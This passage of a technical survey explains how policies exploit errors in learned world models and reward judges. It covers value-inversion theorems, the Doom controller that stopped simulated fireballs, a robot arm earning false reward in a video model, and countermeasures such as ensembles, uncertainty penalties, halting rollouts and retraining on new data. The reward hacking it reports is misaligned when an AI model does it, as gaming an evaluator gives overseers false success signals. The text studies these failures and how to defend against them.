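Selecting from four candidates works best here, and with 19 or more the developer would do better to pick at random. No score is close to 100%, and no error exceeds 28 points. A validation study of eight policies from this mix would include no flawed ones 85% of the time, and in those cases it would find no wrong rankings.

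For success rates, the thickness of the tail matters less than whether some candidates share a flaw that raises their scores just above those of the best policies without it.

### Inversions between a world model and reality

The calculations so far treat the evaluator's error as one number per policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) starts instead from the world model. It compares two transition models, one for the real environment and one learned, which give the probability of each next state for every state and action. The rewards and starting states are the same in both, and a policy's value J is its expected discounted return.

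The paper calls the two models exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) in reality, but J(π′) > J(π) in the learned model.

Exploitation in this sense means that a value inversion exists, even if no optimiser finds the pair of policies and neither policy has a high score.

A pair of models is not exploitable if either model is trivial or the two are equivalent. A model is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value, as the frozen video does. Two models are equivalent if they rank all the policies the same way, even if their values differ. The main theorem is that every other pair is exploitable if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy together with every policy that results from slightly changing its action probabilities, in any state and in any combination.

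The proof depends on how each policy's value responds to small changes in its action probabilities. At a given policy, either some change raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other, or the two values always rise and fall together. In the first case, small steps in that direction and the opposite one give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. In the second case, the models must be equivalent, because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so what holds throughout a small region of policies holds everywhere.

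The theorem still applies if we consider only the set of all policies within some margin of the best one, or only the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

The definition is based on one for reward hacking that Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2022. They compared two reward functions in one environment and proved that, on a policy set containing an open set, any two that are neither trivial nor equivalent are hackable, meaning that they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a theorem that includes theirs as a special case. It also shows that whenever a wrong transition model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would reverse it too. The converse is false, because in some tasks the transitions don't affect the ranking at all.

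A robot evaluator can have both faults, because its success judge serves as the reward function and its video model serves as the transition model. Perfecting only one of them still leaves inversions.

### A finite list of checkpoints

The theorem doesn't apply to a developer choosing among 50 checkpoints, because a finite set of policies contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies and any true reward function, there is another reward function, neither trivial nor equivalent to the true one, that never reverses the true order of two policies, though it may score some pairs as ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that their proof needed, which is that the policies' visits to states and actions do not all lie on one line.

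The paper finds no such guarantee for transition models. Its counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns a reward in both states, one earns nothing in either, and the third earns a reward only in the first state. The first is best and the second worst, whatever the transition probabilities are. Every transition model therefore gives the same ranking, so no model can differ from the true ranking without reversing a pair.

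This counterexample is harmless for selection, because no world model could mislead anyone about those three policies. It rules out a general proof of safety but doesn't show that finite lists usually contain inversions. The paper leaves open which finite sets allow an imperfect but safe model. For a real list of checkpoints, the number and size of any reversals by the evaluator have to be measured.

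### The safe horizon

Many inversions are too small to matter, so the paper also defines a tolerant version. Two models are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies differs by more than ε in reality and by more than ε in the opposite direction in the learned model. The result depends on δ, the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any outcome of a single step, taken over all states and actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no pair of policies is inverted by more than ε as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, is at most

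H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For a per-step error of δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the horizon is H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. A policy can earn at most 11 points over that horizon, so the tolerated inversion is about 9% of the maximum.

The formula comes from a limit on how far a policy's value can differ between the two models. For an effective horizon *h*, that limit is

B = *h* − *h*/(1 + (*h* − 1)δ).

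If the model scores one policy more than ε above another, but the first policy actually performs more than ε worse, then the model's score for at least one of them must be off by more than ε. This is impossible if B is no larger than ε.

A simple case shows that the bound is exact. Suppose a robot earns one point for every step it still holds a cup. One grip never slips, the other drops the cup with a 1% chance at each step, and the learned model swaps the two. Over an effective horizon of 11 steps, the secure grip is worth 11 points and the other 10, but the model predicts 10 for the secure grip and 11 for the other.

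Selection can lose more than 1 point even when the tolerated inversion is 1, because the definition excludes pairs that the model scores almost equally, however much their real performance differs. If the model can misjudge each policy by up to B, the selected policy can be worse than the best candidate by up to 2B, which is 2 points here.

Longer tasks require much more accurate models. At an effective horizon of 40 steps, a per-step error of 0.01 can make the model's estimate of a policy's score wrong by up to 11.2 of 40 points. Keeping that below 2 points would require a per-step error of at most 0.00135. For success rates over a fixed number of steps without discounting, a similar argument shows that a per-step error of δ leads to an error of at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ after T steps. With δ = 0.01, the error can reach 33 percentage points over 40 steps, the number of frames in a WorldGym rollout.

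### How often selection finds an inversion

The safe horizon is a worst-case limit. It takes δ from the worst state and action anywhere, so one badly modelled motion can determine the limit even if no candidate ever makes that motion. It also assumes that the errors at every step push in the most damaging direction.

The theorem also assumes finitely many states, while video models generate images. Real and generated frames nearly always differ in some detail, so a δ computed on whole images would probably be close to 1, and the safe horizon would shrink to about 1 + ε steps. Yet some of these models rank policies well, because most differences between frames don't affect whether the robot succeeds. To use the formula, a developer would need an error measure that counts only the differences that matter to the task, which the theorem doesn't provide.

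An inversion among the policies also does no harm unless selection ends up on the wrong side of it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often that happens with wrong reward functions. They generated small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states, and drew pairs of random reward functions. They used one function in each pair as the true reward and mixtures of the two as proxies. They then optimised policies increasingly hard for each proxy and tracked the true reward.

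Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in which a policy was optimized for a proxy reward. By a theorem of Skalse and colleagues, practically every one of these proxies ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Yet the true reward rose and then fell with harder optimization in only 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how the rewards and environments were sampled, so it isn't an estimate for robots.

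Geometry can explain when harder selection on a proxy reward starts to lower the true reward. The possible frequencies with which policies visit states and take actions form a many-sided solid, and each reward function defines a direction in which value rises. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true one is less than 90 degrees, moving towards higher proxy reward at first raises the true reward too. Once the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face to increase the proxy reward further, and the true reward may fall in the new direction. A learned world model complicates this because changing the transition probabilities changes the solid.

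Karwowski and colleagues also tested a rule that stops optimising once the proxy gains too little per unit of change in the policy, with a threshold that depends on an assumed limit on the angle. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in their experiments. However, the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment, because the rule stops before any true reward within the assumed limit could drop.

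*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether a more powerful optimiser exploits more of a model's errors by comparing the return each planner predicted with the return it then received. It found no evidence that its planner combining gradients with random sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone did. All the planners predicted too high a return, by 2.05 to 2.19 points when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30. Most of this overestimate was common to all the planners, and the study attributes it to the way it trained the model's estimate of long-term value.

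In theory, there is more potential for harm when a policy trains inside the model, because training can move the policy through a continuous range of action probabilities, and a set of this kind always contains an inversion.

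## How policies exploit learned models during training

Training a policy inside a model is also a form of selection. The policy's parameters vary continuously, so there are unlimited candidates, and training moves through them towards whatever raises the model's score.

### Why training moves towards the model's errors

A policy's score inside the learned model is its true success rate plus an error, and each training step follows the slope of that sum. At the policy that would do best in reality, the slope of the true success rate is zero, so training follows only the slope of the error, which moves the policy away from the best one.

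Suppose *x* measures how far a policy's motions are from the recorded ones, its true success rate is 80 − 2*x*² percent, and the model overestimates that rate by 4*x* points. Training stops at *x* = 1, where the predicted rate peaks at 82% and the true rate is 78%. If the overestimate were 3*x*² points instead, the predicted rate would keep rising as the policy moved further from the recordings. At *x* = 4, the model would predict 96% success for a policy that succeeds 48% of the time.

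*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) describes how policies exploit learned models in the basic training loop. The loop collects real data with the current policy, fits a model to the data, improves the policy inside the model until its score stops rising, and repeats. On the harder simulated control tasks, performance was highly unstable because training pushed the policy into regions where the model had seen little data.

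Held-out data didn't stop the policy from exploiting the model, because training moves the policy away from the recorded states. Checking the policy from fresh starting states helped only partly, because the same model still scored the policy and made the same mistakes.

When the policy is run on a real machine between rounds of training, the next round of data includes the states it wrongly sought out, so the refitted model can correct its predictions for them. Each correction requires real failures, and a developer who has only a fixed log can't get these corrections.

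### The monsters that never fired

The best-known case comes from a video game. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a scene from Doom, where monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player dodges left and right. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about 60 seconds). The task counts as solved at an average above 750 over 100 games. They proceeded in five steps:

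1. Play 10,000 games with random moves and record them.
2. Train a network to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. Train a second network, which has a memory, to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies.
4. Train a controller with 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible inside the second network. The controller sees the 64 numbers and the network's memory.
5. Run the controller in the real game.

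Step 4 used an evolutionary search. Each round scored 64 versions of the controller, each over 16 simulated games, and the best versions shaped the next round. A hundred rounds score 6,400 candidates, most of them variations on earlier high scorers.

In early experiments, the search found a controller whose movements sometimes kept the simulated monsters from firing a single fireball in a whole game. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. Movement doesn't have these effects in the real game.

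Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a policy that exploits a learned model usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Their model was trained on recordings of random play, which survives about 210 steps on average, so the data included few long games. The controller could also read the model's memory, like a player who can see the game engine's internal variables, which made it easier for the search to find moves that manipulated that memory.

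To fix this, they made the simulation more random. The second network predicts a distribution over next states, and a temperature setting controls how widely the simulation samples from it. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each controller in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
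| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

A developer who chose the controller with the highest simulated score would have deployed the worst of the five. It lasted 193 steps, compared with 210 for random play. The best controller lasted 1,092 steps and had the second-lowest simulated score.

The fault in the low-temperature rows differs somewhat from the vanishing fireballs. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the player does, because the simulation never samples the outcome in which a fireball forms. As with the frozen video, nearly every policy then gets a nearly perfect score, so the scores can't be used to tell better policies from worse ones during training. This is consistent with the trained policy's score in the real game, which is within sampling error of random play.

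Raising the temperature makes the whole simulation harder, so it can be done without knowing where the model is wrong. But too much randomness makes the game too hard to learn, and the score in the real game fell again at a temperature of 1.30. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing in the real game, and a robot developer would need real trials to do the same.

### Ensembles of models

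Current methods still use ideas from four other countermeasures published between 2018 and 2020, although the original algorithms are outdated. The first is an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same data. Kurutach and colleagues gave each model different initial weights and a different order of training examples, and used the ensemble in two ways.

At every simulated step, a randomly chosen model predicts the next state. If one of five models has a flaw that a policy can exploit only by staying in that model for three steps in a row, the trick works in fewer than 1% of attempts. Every five policy updates, the method also computes the share of the K models in which the new policy beats the old one:

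share = (1/K) × (number of models *k* with Ĵ*ₖ*(new) > Ĵ*ₖ*(old)),

where Ĵ*ₖ* is the policy's return in model *k*. Training inside the ensemble continues while the share is above 70%, so with five models the new policy must do better in at least four. If the share drops and a few more updates don't restore it, the method collects new real data.

Kurutach and colleagues report that, on six simulated bodies including a humanoid, their method matched the best model-free methods with about a hundredth as much real data. The method depends on its five models making errors in different situations. If all five learned from recordings in which closing the fingers nearly always lifts the object, they may all predict the same false grasp, and a vote among them would not catch the error.

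### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, started from a guarantee of the form

J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − C,

where J(π) is the policy's true return and Ĵ(π) its return in the model. If training raises Ĵ by more than C, the true return must rise too. For full-length rollouts,

C = 2γ*r*(ε*ₘ* + 2ε*ₚ*)/(1 − γ)² + 4*r*ε*ₚ*/(1 − γ).

Here *r* is the largest possible reward per step, ε*ₘ* is the model's error per step on its training data, and ε*ₚ* measures how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data. With γ = 0.99, *r* = 1, ε*ₘ* = 0.01 and ε*ₚ* = 0, C is 198. No policy can earn more than 100, so the guarantee is useless at these values.

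Janner and colleagues therefore shortened the rollouts. Their method, MBPO, picks a state at random from the real data, runs the current policy in the model for only *k* steps from there, and trains the policy on many such fragments. It also uses an ensemble. With the model's error under the new policy written as ε′, the penalty for *k*-step fragments simplifies to

C*ₖ* = 2*r* [γ*ᵏ*ε*ₚ*/(1 − γ)² + *k*ε′/(1 − γ)].

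Longer fragments shrink the first term, which comes from relying on data from the old policy, and enlarge the second, which comes from model error. One more step in the model helps as long as γᵏεₚ is larger than ε′. If the policy has moved by εₚ = 0.1 and the model error ε′ is 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If the model error is above 0.1, the best length is zero, so the model doesn't help.

The formula guides the choice of *k* but doesn't certify anything, since C*ₖ* is still nearly 2,000 points in this example. An earlier version assumed that model error grows as fast as the worst case allows when the policy changes, and it always gave *k* = 0. Janner and colleagues then measured that growth and found that error rose more slowly as the policy moved away from the data when the model had trained on more data, which justified using the model. They report that MBPO learned from less real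 data than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones.

Short rollouts can be used without knowing where the model is wrong, but they assume that the model is accurate for a few steps from any real state, and that the real states cover the places where the policy will go. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that if the rollouts are too short, the policy optimises its immediate rewards and neglects the future. A rollout that ends before the eggplant reaches the pot also can't yield a success rate, so short rollouts help with training but not with scoring a whole task.

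### Penalties and halts

The other two countermeasures are for developers who have only a fixed log. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

penalised reward = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*).

The function *u* estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let U(π) be the total penalty a policy collects, and suppose that the model's return for any policy is wrong by at most U(π). The penalised score Ĵ(π) − U(π) then can't exceed the true return J(π), and it can't fall below J(π) − 2U(π). Since training picks the policy π\* with the highest penalised score,

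J(π\*) ≥ Ĵ(π\*) − U(π\*) ≥ Ĵ(π) − U(π) ≥ J(π) − 2U(π)

for every other policy π. The selected policy does at least as well as its penalised score promised, so there is no winner's curse, and it nearly matches any policy that stays where the model is reliable.

Suppose the model predicts a return of 70 for a familiar grasp and 90 for an unfamiliar one, with penalties of 2 and 30. The penalised scores are 68 and 60, so training keeps the familiar grasp. If the real returns are 70 and 85, the penalty has lowered the return by 15 points.

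The proof assumes that *u* is large enough everywhere the model is wrong, but nobody can compute the true error without knowing the real dynamics. In practice, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out, MOPO uses a rule of thumb based on an ensemble. The proof therefore applies to an ideal penalty that MOPO only approximates.

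*MOReL* (2020) draws a hard line instead of charging a gradual price. It sorts every pair of state and action into known or unknown. An unknown pair sends the simulated robot to an extra state called HALT, which it never leaves, with a reward of −κ. A known pair gets the model's usual prediction and reward. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the practical test, which is

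unknown if the largest distance between any two models' predicted next states > threshold.

MOReL ends a rollout when the predictions of several models differ by more than a threshold. If three models predict that a pushed cup will move 2, 3 and 9 centimetres, the largest difference is 7 centimetres, so a threshold of 5 would end the rollout there. This method assumes that one threshold can separate trustworthy predictions from the rest. If the threshold is too high, the policy can still exploit model errors, and if it is too low, the policy is confined to what is already in the log.

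Some later variants drop the negative reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout and gives zero reward from then on. This deters a policy only if continuing would have earned it positive reward. If the reward at every step is negative, for example because of an energy penalty, the policy can score higher by ending the rollout early.

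*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOPO and MOReL assume a known reward function. A robot evaluator's success judge, however, is a learned model, and it can misclassify a video even when every world model in the ensemble predicts that same video.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots from logged data. Penalties don't always help, though. In *Dream-MPC*, a study of planning inside learned models, Spieler and Behnke (2026) added a penalty based on disagreement between critics to two existing planners. On eight simulated humanoid tasks, the first planner's average score fell from 761 to 166, almost entirely because its score on one reaching task fell from 5,037 to 399. The second planner also scored lower on the reaching task, but its average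 on the other seven tasks rose from 289 to 370. These figures are rough because there were only three training runs per task.

The same study tested whether disagreement between critics indicates where predictions are wrong. In a simulated dog-running task, episodes with more disagreement tended to have larger errors in estimated value, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.68 depending on how the actions were chosen. Disagreement therefore helps identify errors, but correlations of this size still leave many episodes where the critics agree and are wrong.

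### Stopping a rollout when errors add up

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, combine long rollouts with two rules for stopping them. The first, which resembles MOReL's, stops a rollout when the ensemble's uncertainty at the current state and action passes a threshold. The second adds up the information lost at each step and stops the rollout when the total passes another threshold. This catches rollouts that never enter a badly modelled region but accumulate small errors over hundreds of steps.

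To measure that loss, their method, Infoprop, treats the ensemble's predictions like readings from several noisy sensors. It fuses them into one best estimate, then compares two variances. One is the randomness of the real system, A, and the other is the disagreement between the models, D. For a single number such as a wheel's angle, the variance that remains after inferring the real state from the model's sample is

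A × D/(A + D).

Suppose real randomness in the system has variance A = 1 and disagreement between the learned models has variance D. With D = 0.25, the variance left in the real state once the prediction is known is 0.2, so the prediction is still a fairly accurate guide to the real state. With D = 4, the remaining variance is 0.8, and the prediction has lost most of its information about the real state. Older rollout methods add model disagreement to the simulated motion as if it were real randomness, so they exaggerate how unpredictable the system is.

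In the main hardware test, the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over unless its motors react quickly, learned to race. The method alternated between driving the real robot, refitting the models, and training in simulation. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy clearly beat a conventional controller that plans with a model. Frauenknecht and colleagues are reviewing their own methods, and they assume that the models are unbiased wherever uncertainty is low. That assumption would fail if every model wrongly predicted that the same grasp would succeed. The method also needs fresh real data in each round.

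### Repairing the model with human preferences

Penalties and halts keep the policy away from the model's errors. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) try to remove the errors instead. They show a person two imagined rollouts and ask which is more realistic, because people easily spot impossible physics.

People who compare rollouts from a learned model have to be asked which one is more realistic. Suppose a model of a maze lets the player pass through a wall, so that one rollout reaches the goal in three steps by doing this while another takes seven. Someone who is asked which rollout is better at the task may well choose the first, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploit.

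Let L be the log-probability that the model assigns to a rollout, added up over its steps. RENEW models the chance that a person prefers rollout 1 to rollout 2 as

1 / (1 + e^(L₂ − L₁)),

and adjusts the model until these chances match the answers. If the wall-crossing rollout has L = −2 and the ordinary one has L = −4, the formula gives the ordinary one a 12% chance of being preferred. A person who prefers it pushes the model to make wall-crossing less likely.

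A single comparison gives little information about a whole dynamics model. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch on comparisons, they needed around a million to match 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW saves comparisons by starting rollouts more often in states where the members of an ensemble disagree. The table shows the share of transitions that models of simulated mazes predicted correctly before and after 1,600 comparisons.

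| Maze size | Before repair | Random starting states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, comparisons from random starting states made the model worse than before, while RENEW improved it.

These are early results. In the from-scratch tests, a program that knew the true dynamics made the comparisons in place of people. The experiments measure prediction errors, which are weak evidence of how well a policy trained in the repaired model would perform. In the largest maze, the model still gets about one transition in 20 wrong, and a single gap in a wall is enough for a policy to exploit. RENEW looks for errors where the ensemble's models disagree, so it will also tend to miss errors they all share.

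### A case with little exploitation

Optimising inside a learned model doesn't always produce a large gap between predicted and actual returns. Spieler and Behnke tested a version of Dream-MPC without the uncertainty penalty. At each step, the planner takes five action sequences from a trained policy, improves each slightly using the model's gradient, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again. On the task of swinging a two-part pendulum upright, they found only small differences between predicted and actual returns over three training runs, with ten test episodes for each.

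They suggest two reasons. The planner looks only 15 steps ahead in this version, so errors have little time to accumulate. It also replans from the real state after every action, which corrects a wrong prediction before the policy can build on it. In addition, the planner makes only one small improvement per step, which is a much weaker search than thousands of rounds of training.

This comparison covers one task, and Spieler and Behnke caution that models of other tasks may be less accurate. The planner scored only about 147 out of a possible 1,000, so the comparison covers mostly low returns and is weaker evidence of whether the model would overrate a policy that seemed to do very well. On the running-dog task, a related planner overestimated long-term value early in training and underestimated it later, so the direction of the error can change within one run.

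## Robot and driving policies trained inside video world models

Several groups have recently used video world models to train VLA policies by reinforcement learning, and these policies have also exploited errors in the models. Three of the systems, World-VLA-Loop, WoVR and HaWMPO, address the problem in different ways, and their developers tested all three in simulation and on real robots.

### How the training works

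All three systems start from OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that has already learned the tasks from demonstrations. The policy runs closed-loop inside the world model, with a reward model as the success judge. After a group of rollouts, training makes the actions in the better ones more likely. This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, give the weight of each rollout as

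advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

In a group of eight rollouts with four successes, each success has an advantage of 0.94. If only one of the eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.47, so a single false success among seven failures pushes the policy more than twice as hard as each success in the evenly split group. This most affects policies that rarely succeed, which are also the ones developers most want to improve.

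### The arm that moved in front of the cube

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, trained a Franka robot arm to push a cube into a dustpan. Training in the world model reduced the original policy's imprecise pushing, but the policy then settled on moving in front of the cube. The world model did not capture the spatial details of this motion, so the policy could earn reward for it. The team calls this reward hacking and shows it in example rollouts, without counting how often it happened.

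The team had expected trouble with near misses, so it trained the world model on about 50 successes and 50 near misses per task, from human operators and the original policy. Leaving out the near misses reduced the share of generated videos with the correct outcome from about 90% to between 54% and 66%. But near misses by the original policy don't show what a policy will do after further training.

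The cure was to retrain the world model on the new policy's behaviour:

1. Run the trained policy on the real robot and record its successes and near misses.
2. Add these recordings to the data and fit the world model again.
3. Repeat the reinforcement learning in the new world model, starting from the original policy.

Restarting from the original policy discards any exploits the policy learned in the first round. After the second round, the policy pushed more precisely and succeeded in 16 of 30 real trials, compared with 12 after the first round and 8 before any reinforcement learning. The exploit therefore didn't make the first-round policy measurably worse than the original. The difference between 12 and 16 successes is about one standard error, which is weak evidence that the second round helped on this task.

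On six simulated tasks in LIBERO, the average success rate rose from 82.9% to 95.7% after one round of training. Policies trained in LIBERO itself, with the correct images and rewards, averaged 98% to 99% over whole groups of tasks. Liu and colleagues left out LIBERO's longest tasks because the generated video deteriorates badly after about 300 frames.

### More data or the policy's own data

Retraining the world model both adds data and takes that data from a new policy. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *WoVR*. They started from a grasp that succeeds in the world model but fails in reality, and they attribute such errors partly to the policy drifting away from the model's training data.

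They trained one world model on 1,500 rollouts of the original policy and improved the policy inside it. They then collected 1,000 rollouts from the improved policy and refitted the model. For comparison, they trained other world models only on the original policy's rollouts. The table shows average success on two LIBERO task groups, Spatial and Object, for a policy trained on one demonstration per task.

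| Training data for the world model | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 rollouts of the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 rollouts of the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the original policy and 1,000 of the improved one | 82.5% |

With the same amount of data, the policy's own rollouts added 5 points more than extra rollouts of the original policy did. This supports Liu and colleagues' explanation of why their fix works. But 25.8 of the 32.5 points gained came from the first, uncorrected world model.

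WoVR also starts some rollouts shortly before the point where the original policy typically fails, with real frames as context. Like the short rollouts in MBPO, these leave fewer steps for errors to accumulate. Starting every rollout at the beginning of the episode lowered the success rate from 82.5% to 79.7%. The model keeps the episode's first real frame as a fixed reference, which reduces drift in the scene.

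Across all four LIBERO task groups, WoVR raised the success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, an earlier method that trains a policy inside a world model without refitting the world model, reached 50.9%. Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO reached only 44.6% with the same 2,500 rollouts, because it used each one only to update the policy. A world model fitted to those rollouts can generate many more, so developers accept the risk that the policy will exploit the model's errors. WoVR also raised the success rate of a stronger original policy from 88.1% to 96.0%.

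### Discounting doubtful rewards

HaWMPO keeps one world model throughout and reduces the reward for rollouts that look unreliable. A separate network gives each eight-frame clip a hallucination score H, with higher scores for less reliable video. The reward R then becomes

adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × R,

where α sets the strength of the discount. This resembles MOPO's uncertainty penalty, but the score comes from a network that learned to recognise bad predictions, and not from disagreement between models. Chen and colleagues trained that network by generating clips from recorded actions and comparing them with the real video in depth, motion and appearance, along with a measure of image quality.

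They then tested it on 50 human-labelled clips. Given one hallucinated clip and one sound clip, the network scored the hallucinated one higher about 94% of the time. Image quality alone did worse than guessing, at 31%, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better.

GRPO compares rewards only within a group, so by the published formula the discount has no effect when a doubtful rollout is the group's only success, which is when a false success has the most influence. Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight succeed, and the network's score halves the reward of one. Without the discount, both have an advantage of 1.62. With it, the trusted success gets 2.18 and the doubtful one 0.84, as intended. But if the doubtful rollout is the only success, halving its reward also halves the group's standard deviation, and its advantage stays at 2.47.

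On three LIBERO task groups, HaWMPO raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 63.7%. The same training without the discount, which Chen and colleagues use as their version of WoVR, reached 60.9%. That version had no refitting step and scored 49.6% on the Object group. Jiang and colleagues report 76.2% there for WoVR without refitting, from an almost identical starting policy. HaWMPO's lead over this baseline may therefore be weak evidence of how it compares with WoVR as WoVR's developers train it.

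The best value of α also depended on the tasks. On the Goal group, HaWMPO scored 61.6% with α = 0.3, 64.0% without any discount, and 66.2% with α = 1. Choosing α by these test scores brings back the winner's curse, so the 66.2% is probably a little too high.

### Gains on real robots

The table pools each system's real trials across all its tasks on the same robot. The last column gives the gain and its standard error, which assumes independent trials.

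| System and robot | Trials per policy | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-VLA-Loop, first round, Franka arm | 60 | 20% | 38% | 18 ± 8 |
| World-VLA-Loop, second round, Franka arm | 60 | 20% | 52% | 32 ± 8 |
| WoVR, Franka arm | 90 | 51% | 80% | 29 ± 7 |
| WoVR, Piper arm | 90 | 16% | 29% | 13 ± 6 |
| HaWMPO, G1 humanoid | 40 | 68% | 80% | 13 ± 10 |

Training inside a video world model can clearly improve a real robot, even though policies exploit the model. The evidence is strongest for WoVR on the Franka arm and for the second round of World-VLA-Loop. HaWMPO's gain of five successes in 40 trials could be chance, and Chen and colleagues call it preliminary. HaWMPO beat their version of WoVR on the same robot by three successes.

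The gains also depend on the robot. WMPO gained about 3 points over the original policy on the Piper arm, which has noisier sensing and less stable control, compared with 13 on the Franka arm. WoVR gained more on both arms. When Jiang and colleagues trained a different VLA policy, π0.5, for the Piper arm, its success rate rose from 34.4% to 56.7%.

These trials measure how much the trained policies improved, not whether their simulated scores were accurate. A policy can improve by 30 points in reality while its score in the world model rises by 60.

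### Seven world models as training environments

The choice of world model matters a great deal. In *WorldArena 2.0*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the same π0.5 policy in seven world models, each fitted to the same 3,000 recorded trajectories. The tasks were pressing a bell and repositioning a bottle in RoboTwin, a hand-built simulator for two-armed robots. They also measured the results in RoboTwin, which stands in for the real world in this test.

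| Training environment | Bell | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| iVideoGPT | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| IRASim | 53.1% | 61.3% |
| OpenSora | 56.3% | 60.2% |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| RoboScape | 68.8% | 60.7% |
| Ctrl-World | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| WoVR | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| RoboTwin itself | 87.3% | 78.9% |

No world model made the policy worse, but none came close to the true simulator, RoboTwin, on both tasks. On the bell task, training in WoVR's model produced 72% of the improvement from training in RoboTwin, while training in iVideoGPT's produced 20%. On the bottle task, WoVR's model produced 51% and Ctrl-World's produced 66%, so no model was best on both tasks.

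Shang and colleagues attribute the small gains of the three weakest models to poor video quality, but their measurements only partly support this. IRASim and Ctrl-World had nearly equal image quality scores on RoboTwin (0.349 and 0.352), yet Ctrl-World's gain on the bell task was almost three times as large. Ctrl-World was better at moving the arm along the correct path (0.477 against 0.364), which fits the earlier finding that following the actions matters more than looking realistic.

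The results also depend on the success judge, which in the table is a small network trained on the recorded data. When a general vision-language model judged the rollouts instead, the bell result fell by about 13 points for both Cosmos-Predict-2.5 and RoboScape. Changing the judge can therefore lower results as much as replacing a good world model with a poor one.

It is unclear how well these results would carry over to a real robot. In a separate test, Shang and colleagues used six world models to generate training data and to plan actions. The rank correlation between the models' success rates in RoboTwin and on a real robot was 0.35, which is indistinguishable from zero with only six models. The correlation between RoboTwin and LIBERO was 0.77.

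### Choosing among action plans at run time

A world model can also help a trained policy without changing it. *WorldLine* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a policy propose 2 to 32 action sequences for a scene, predicted the video each would produce, and executed the one that a vision-language model rated most likely to complete the task. The test took place in RoboTwin, which was held out of WorldLine's training.

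With 32 candidates, the success rate of π0.5 rose from 58.9% to 78.0%, and that of a second policy, LingBot-VLA, rose from 41.0% to 62.4%. Success tended to rise with the number of candidates, though Zheng and colleagues note that it may not rise at every step because the judge makes mistakes. Adding candidates helped much less with other simulators.

A rough calculation shows how such mistakes limit the gain. Suppose the evaluator correctly labels 74% of successes and 74% of failures, which is WorldLine's average accuracy in a separate test, and the robot executes a random candidate among those labelled successes. By Bayes' rule, the chosen plan then works at most 80% of the time for π0.5 and 66% for LingBot-VLA, however many candidates the policy generates. Eight candidates would be enough to reach these limits, and the measured rates are close to them.

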